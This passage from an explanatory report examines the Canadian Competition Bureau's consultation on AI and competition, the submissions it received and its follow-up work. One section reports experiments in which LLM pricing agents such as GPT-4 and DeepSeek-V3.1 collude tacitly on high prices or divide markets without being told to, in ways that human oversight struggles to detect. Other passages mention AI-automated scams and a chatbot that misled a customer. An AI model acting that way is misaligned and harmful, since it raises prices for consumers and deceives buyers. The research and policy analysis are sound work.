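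But the study does not prove tacit collusion. The researchers did not know whether competing stations used the same software, so a shared supplier could have caused some of the increase. They also had no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any company. The Bureau was right that nobody had proved tacit algorithmic collusion in a real market, but its phrase "not yet been observed" was too strong. Its passage on the subject leaves out the German study, even though a version had been public since January 2021 and three of the four authors then worked at Queen's University in Ontario or the Bank of Canada.

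### Language models as pricing agents

Language models do not need a long training period in each market, which removes one practical objection to the earlier experiments. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a market like Calvano's but had GPT-4 set the prices. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and gave it recent prices and its own notes, but did not tell it to collude. They tested two prompts, running each 21 times for 300 periods.

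Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Profits were close to the monopoly level when the prompt warned against actions that "undermine profitability", and lower when it mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The researchers then went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set higher prices, so concern about price wars helped cause the high prices. In an August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers report that the main findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

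Other models can behave differently. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the prompt that had produced the higher prices, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the other prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. Garra tested three remedies. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but did not fully solve the problem. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a new competitor had the strongest effect.

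Bichler and colleagues found that the way a firm sets up the same kind of agent can also affect whether prices stay high. Agents that chose a new price every period and could see the full record of recent prices could keep prices high even when the products were identical. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their strategy only every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. Agents can also collude without setting prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell divided the market between them.

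These experiments show that tacit collusion can arise without instructions, but not how often it does in practice. Real markets have changing demand and new competitors, and Garra's results suggest that new competitors matter a lot. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite 2026 research by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That is not by itself evidence of collusion, because software that predicts what each customer will pay could also raise markups. The German study is still the most direct evidence from a real market.

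### Deceptive marketing

A company can deceive buyers about AI or use AI to deceive them about something else. For false claims about AI, the Competition Bureau relies on guidance that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in February 2023. A seller might exaggerate what an AI product can do, promise without good reason that it works better than an ordinary product, or describe a product as AI when it is not. The FTC also warns against failing to analyse a product's risks, which is not itself a false claim but may easily lead to one. False claims harm competitors as well as buyers, because they can take sales away from firms that describe their products honestly.

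In its submission to the OECD, the Bureau adds that pricing software creates another opportunity for deception. The software needs a lot of data, and a firm might mislead customers about what it collects, why, or who it shares the data with.

Dishonest sellers can also use AI to produce scripts, emails and phone calls. The discussion paper's examples are deceptive telemarketing and deceptive prize notices, which tell people they have won something but require them to pay to collect it. Automation can make a scam profitable even if it fools very few people, because each attempt costs less. As a hypothetical example, suppose one call in 1,000 brings in $500. If a person makes the calls at $2 each, the scam loses $1,500 per 1,000 calls, but if software makes them at 10 cents each, it earns $400. Deepfakes, which are digitally altered voices, images or videos, could also raise the success rate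 by making a caller sound like someone the victim trusts.

Existing law already covers these practices, because it applies to misleading claims whether a person or a machine writes them. Enforcement is the harder problem, since a few people can now reach far more victims. Many respondents to the consultation supported labels on AI-made content, but these would help little against a fraudster who leaves them off. The Bureau gives no figures on how common any of these practices are in Canada.

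### Human oversight

The Competition Bureau warns that AI could exclude or discriminate without being instructed to, and suggests that firms may need people to identify and correct such decisions. A dominant firm could not defend itself by saying it gave no such instructions, because harm to competition is now enough for an order to stop the conduct. A financial penalty still requires intent, which may be hard to prove if no person made the decision. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

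Oversight also requires that people can overrule the software in practice. Clark and Ershov report that, according to developers, a large majority of firms that adopt pricing algorithms let them run without human intervention. A landlord who must justify every departure from a recommended rent may also have little control, so the Bureau examined that kind of pressure in the RealPage and Yardi case.

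A manager who reviews prices one at a time could notice a price below cost, but a price set through tacit collusion looks like any other profitable price. To detect collusion, the firm would have to test how its software reacts to competitors. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could run such tests in simulated markets before firms use the software, and flag programs that punish price cuts. Bichler and colleagues add that checking the model and its prompt is not enough, because the information an agent receives also affects its prices. But a firm that discovers its software is colluding tacitly has little reason to intervene, since the high prices are profitable and, without an agreement, probably legal.

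## What did the Bureau ask, what was it told, and what did it do next?

The Competition Bureau ended each of the discussion paper's three sections with questions for the public, eight in all. The table gives them in shortened form.

| Subject | Question | What an answer could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | Does the list of AI technologies leave any out? | New kinds of product to watch |
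| Technologies | Which of them matter most in Canada? | A guide to where the Bureau needs expertise |
| Markets | Does the description of AI markets fit Canada, and is anything missing? | Corrections to an account based largely on foreign reports |
| Markets | What affects Canadian firms' access to compute, data and AI models? | Evidence of shortages, harsh contract terms or refusals to supply |
| Competition | What other factors can affect competition in AI? | Harms or safeguards that the Bureau missed |
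| Competition | What other features of the sector bear on these factors? | Facts for judging how serious a harm is |
| Competition | Which of the possible issues matter most in Canada? | Priorities for enforcement |
| Competition | Which AI topics would suit a market study? | Subjects on which the Bureau could seek to compel evidence |

Half of the questions are specifically about Canada, the subject on which the paper had the least evidence. None is about whether Parliament should change the Competition Act, though this became one of the main disputes among respondents.

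The consultation opened on 20 March 2024. Baker McKenzie's *Competition Bureau seeks comments on the effects of artificial intelligence on competition* (2024) gives the original deadline as 4 May. The Competition Bureau's *Feedback form* gives a later deadline of 7 July, so respondents had 109 days instead of 45. The Bureau promised to publish every submission unless its author asked for confidentiality.

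### The policy toolkit

The Bureau's starting point when advising governments is that they should rely on market forces, and intervene as lightly as possible where those are not enough. In the paper, it applies to AI the four indicators of a competitive market from its Competition Policy Assessment Toolkit, a step-by-step guide for policymakers.

One indicator is whether businesses can easily enter and expand. The Bureau advises governments to write technology-neutral rules, harmonise them across borders and review them regularly. It also warns that regulation can burden small firms more than large ones. A hypothetical $200,000 audit would cost a firm with $1 million in revenue a fifth of that revenue, but the cost would be negligible for a firm with $100 billion in revenue. The Bureau therefore suggests some rules could vary with a firm's size. Governments could also improve access to data,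 compute, expertise and capital, and support open-source models.

Businesses should also be free to set the price, quality and quantity of what they sell. A rule that makes every firm offer the same quality removes the reason to offer something better. The Bureau warns against needless restrictions on open-source and other AI business models. If a law made developers monitor every use of their models, for example, a company that provides its model through an API could comply, but one that lets people download it could not.

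Businesses also need a strong incentive to compete. Caps on profit or market share can weaken it, and a duty to publish prices can too, because competitors can also read them. The German petrol stations in the study of pricing software had to publish their prices, which would have made it easy for software to detect a competitor's price cut. The Bureau advises that AI standards should not make firms share pricing plans or costs, or lead them all to sell identical products.

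The last indicator is how easily customers can switch suppliers. The Bureau favours interoperability, which lets products from different companies work together, and data portability, which lets customers take their data to a new supplier. Interoperability often requires common standards, so it can conflict with the warning about identical products. A standard for how software sends requests to a model would make switching easier without limiting the quality of the model's answers, but a standard for the answers themselves might well limit it.

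This advice is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that it makes no recommendations, and little of it comes from research on Canadian AI markets. According to the notes, the advice on neutrality, harmonisation and regular reviews comes from the Bureau's own 2017 study of financial technology, and much of the rest comes from the British competition authority.

### Who answered, and who did not

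The Bureau received 28 submissions, including some from individuals, consumer groups, think tanks, academics, lawyers, industry associations and large technology companies. But in *Tech giants say they're a boon to AI development*, an article for the Canadian business news site The Logic, Hemmadi (2024) found no notable Canadian AI companies among the published responses.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all named one such company, Cohere of Toronto, as a leading competitor in foundation models. Cohere rents computing power from Google and counts Nvidia, Oracle and Salesforce among its investors, so it could have told the Bureau a great deal about a Canadian developer's access to compute. The published responses include the cloud companies' view of Cohere's position but not Cohere's own. Cohere and others may have answered in confidence, and a developer might well hesitate to criticise its suppliers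 in public.

### Partnerships and barriers to entry

According to Hemmadi, Amazon described "intense competition at all levels" of AI and saw no need for new AI-specific rules. Google pointed to the growing number of new AI companies. Amazon and Microsoft argued that their partnerships with developers help keep the sector lively. Microsoft said that a start-up gains money, sometimes computing power, and credibility with other investors, while the larger company can build on the start-up's inventions. It added that large technology companies were forming partnerships instead of buying start-ups.

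The Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, a think tank that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, saw that choice as the problem. It called such deals possible "acquisitions by stealth" because the funding can give the larger company a lot of indirect control, and it asked the Bureau to examine whether they are really mergers. Salesforce, which sells business software, feared that customers would have to use a particular cloud provider to get a particular model, and that the start-ups' products might work less well with those of other technology firms. Salesforce had its own interest as an investor in Cohere, which presents itself as independent of the cloud companies.

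Microsoft and the Anti-Monopoly Project could both be right, because a deal can rescue a start-up and also give its investor control. The Bureau would need to know the terms of a particular deal to decide whether it is harmful, and neither side's general argument includes them. The US Federal Trade Commission later obtained such details for three partnerships.

Several business groups argued that it is easy enough for new firms to enter the AI market. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce, which represents a network of nearly 200,000 businesses, cited a 2022 count of 1,696 Canadian AI start-ups in its *Consultation on artificial intelligence and competition* (2024). It argued that a smaller, more efficient model may outperform one trained on more data. It conceded that computing power seemed "relatively concentrated", but argued that concentration does not reliably indicate weak competition. It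 also expected AI funding in the 2024 federal budget to give small firms better access to computing power.

NetChoice, an American trade association of online companies, called it a misconception that a few firms control AI (*Comments on Artificial Intelligence and Competition Discussion Paper*, 2024). The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, found no clear evidence of substantial barriers to entry (Omaar and Prabhakar, *Comments to the Competition Bureau Canada on Artificial Intelligence and Competition*, 2024).

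Some of the business groups' examples do not show that new firms can succeed without a large company's help. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce names OpenAI as an innovative start-up, and NetChoice says that OpenAI and DeepMind have often surpassed established firms. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, and Google had owned DeepMind for ten years. NetChoice also cites Alpaca, a chatbot that cost less than $600 to make. It cost so little because researchers at Stanford University adapted a model that Meta had already trained. Alpaca is good evidence that open models make it cheaper to build an AI product, but it is little evidence of what a new foundation model costs to develop.

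### Is the current law enough?

On 28 June 2024, just after Parliament had strengthened the Competition Act again, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce argued that the law already covered tying, bundling, exclusive dealing and anti-competitive mergers, and that further intervention was premature. NetChoice had reached a similar conclusion on 29 April, before the new presumption against mergers that increase concentration took effect. NetChoice accepted that an established AI firm's refusal to supply essential data or compute could be an abuse of dominance, and wanted the Bureau to enforce the existing law rather than seek AI-specific rules. It also warned that heavy regulation could help China overtake Western developers.

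These groups have a strong case on conduct by a dominant firm. The Act applies whatever technology a firm uses, and abuse of dominance became easier to prove in December 2023. Their case is weaker on collusion. CCIA, an international trade association of technology and communications companies, argued that section 45 of the Act already makes collusion illegal whether or not firms use an algorithm, but section 45 requires an agreement, which tacit collusion lacks.

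In *L'intelligence artificielle et la concurrence* (2024), the Quebec consumer group Option consommateurs doubted that the Act's definition of an anti-competitive agreement would cover autonomous algorithms. It contrasted the Act with American law, under which the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices without proving an agreement.

CCIA also said there were no specific examples of competitors using algorithms to collude. Option consommateurs cited one, a 2015 case in which the US Justice Department charged an online seller with coordinating prices with others through an algorithm. The case disproves CCIA's claim, but because the seller acted deliberately, it fits CCIA's view that ordinary cartel law can deal with such conduct. CCIA based its claim on the Bureau's statement that nobody had yet observed tacit algorithmic collusion in a real market. The Bureau unintentionally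 strengthened an argument against new rules by leaving out the German petrol study.

For mergers, Option consommateurs proposed three warning signs that do not depend on market share: the merger could speed up coordination between algorithms, the buyer wants the other firm's database, or the buyer wants its algorithm. The last two could flag the purchase of a start-up with valuable data but no sales. The group also wanted merging firms to describe their datasets and algorithms when necessary, as Brazil's competition authority had required in one investigation. The warning signs would help the Bureau choose which deals to examine, but they would not prove harm, since a firm may buy data to improve its product.

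### Personal prices, labels and data

Consumer and marketing groups disagreed about personalised prices. Option consommateurs feared that companies could charge each customer nearly the most they would pay. It added that such prices are hard to compare and that false discounts become harder to prove when a product has no single regular price. Bill C-56 had recently added "excessive and unfair selling prices" to the conduct that can count as abuse of dominance, but the group noted that nobody yet knew how this would apply.

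The Canadian Marketing Association's *Submission to the Competition Bureau* (2024) emphasises the discounts that customers get when companies know their interests. The two positions are partly compatible, because software can lower the price for one customer and raise it for another. Which effect is larger depends on whether customers can easily buy elsewhere, and the association accepts that pricing algorithms can encourage "opportunistic behaviour" where competition is weak.

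Option consommateurs wanted companies to disclose whenever they use AI to create or retouch an advertisement. The Canadian Marketing Association wanted disclosure only when the use of AI is not obvious, so that people do not see too many disclaimers. Option consommateurs also asked for guidelines on how companies use chatbots, because telling customers that an answer came from a chatbot does not correct a wrong answer. It cited the 2024 case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a British Columbia tribunal found that the airline's chatbot had misled a customer about fares for people travelling because of a death in the family.

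The two groups also wanted different things on data. Option consommateurs wanted the law to make every company transfer a customer's data on request, as Quebec's law would from September 2024. The portability right in Bill C-27 would have applied only where the government had set up a framework for sharing data. The Canadian Marketing Association broadly supported the Bureau's four indicators, but asked the Bureau to recognise what established firms had invested in their datasets. Giving competitors access to those datasets could make entry easier but could also reduce the incentive to build them. Portability reduces that incentive less, because each customer decides whether to move their data.

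### The What We Heard report

On 27 January 2025 the Competition Bureau (2025) published its summary of the responses, *Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Competition: What We Heard*. The Bureau drafted it partly with AI, and its staff reviewed and edited the final text.

In its later submission to the OECD, the Competition Bureau described a "high degree of consensus" that rules should be technology-neutral and based on principles such as transparency, consent and non-discrimination. The Canadian Marketing Association had proposed almost the same three principles, and the Bureau had recommended neutrality in the discussion paper. The Bureau's description leaves out a disagreement about what neutrality requires. NetChoice used the idea to argue against new rules for AI, while Option consommateurs used it to argue that the law should cover collusion by algorithms even without an agreement.

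Respondents disagreed more openly about barriers to entry. Some stressed large firms' control of chips, cloud computing and data, while others thought that synthetic data and open-source models gave new firms a way in. According to Baker McKenzie's account of the report, some respondents also pointed to successful AI start-ups that had not needed large firms' data. Those examples address the concern about data but not the one about chips and cloud computing. Respondents who saw high barriers suggested protecting access to training data, attracting more varied investment and promoting fairer partnerships.

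Respondents also told the Bureau that AI has higher marginal costs than other digital products, so each extra use costs the supplier more. This limits the paper's point about economies of scale. In the earlier example of a $1 billion model, if serving each customer cost another $100, the total cost per customer would be $1,100 with a million customers and $110 with 100 million. The smaller developer's cost per customer would be 10 times the larger one's, instead of 100 times. But both developers would also need more compute, which would give a company that controls it more power over them.

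More than a third of the submissions raised concerns about deceptive marketing, according to Baker McKenzie. Respondents broadly agreed that labels on AI-made content could help, but some wanted them on all such content and others only where the risk of deception was higher. Several doubted that current law could deal with collusion by AI. The Competition Bureau concluded only that it "remains to be seen" whether existing laws are effective. It was firmer about investment by large established firms, which it called an area to monitor.

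The responses did little to fill the gap in Canadian evidence. The Competition Bureau's OECD submission contains no figures on Canadian AI markets from the consultation. Many respondents encouraged the Bureau to do more research, including market studies. They suggested studying partnerships and acquisitions, competition within and between the stages of AI production, anti-competitive uses of AI, and how Canadian regulation compares with that of other countries. They also wanted a consistent definition of AI, perhaps adapted from legislation. The bill containing the most obvious definition to adapt had died three weeks before the report came out.

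### What followed

The Bureau links some of its later work to the consultation. On 16 September 2024 it held a summit on AI and competition, with more than 500 participants. Boswell (2024), in *Canada's Competition Summit 2024*, opened it with an early account of the 28 submissions. The Competition Bureau (2024) described the summit and the consultation as parts of the same effort to understand AI. Its summit report, the first it drafted with the help of AI, listed the need for transparency and international cooperation among its main conclusions and called the role of large technology companies "contentious". According to *Le Bureau de la concurrence participe au Sommet du G7*, the Bureau's contributions to the G7's work on AI and competition built on both the summit and the consultation.

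The link to the Bureau's next consultation, on algorithmic pricing, is less direct. Pricing algorithms were one of the most common themes in the AI responses, and the Bureau presents the two consultations together in its OECD submission, but it does not say that one led to the other. The Bureau published a discussion paper on algorithmic pricing and took comments from 10 June to 4 August 2025. The paper distinguishes dynamic pricing, which responds to market conditions such as demand, from personalised pricing, which uses data about the customer. The Bureau also found that more than 60 companies offer algorithmic pricing services in Canada, the kind of Canadian fact that the AI paper lacks.

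The pricing consultation drew more than 100 submissions. In its report of 22 January 2026, the Competition Bureau (2026) reported that respondents saw gains in efficiency but also risks of anti-competitive behaviour and too little openness about data. They wanted regulation that would address harm without stifling innovation. Lexpert's *Algorithmic pricing could spur anticompetitive behaviour* reports that respondents called algorithmic pricing unfair, discriminatory and predatory. People chose whether to respond, so the answers do not measure what Canadians in general think, although Lexpert calls the exercise a survey in its headline.

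The Bureau did not announce a market study of AI in its January 2025 release or its November 2025 OECD submission. In the submission, it promised to keep expanding its knowledge so that it could respond quickly.

In October 2025 the Competition Bureau (2025) published draft guidelines on anti-competitive conduct and agreements that cover some of the same harms as the AI paper, but it explained them as a response to changes in the Competition Act since 2022. According to Lexpert's *Competition Bureau seeks public feedback on anti-competitive guidelines*, they cover refusal to supply, margin squeezing, tying and self-preferencing, all of which the AI paper discusses. Comments closed on 29 January 2026, but in September Fasken still described the guidelines as proposed. The Bureau is using the draft until it publishes a final version. It also cites the changes in the Act as the reason for its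 draft cartel guidelines of July 2026, on which it took comments until 13 September.

The dispute over labels moved to another part of government. In July 2026 Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, asked Canadians for their views on AI transparency, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Human or AI bot?* (2026).
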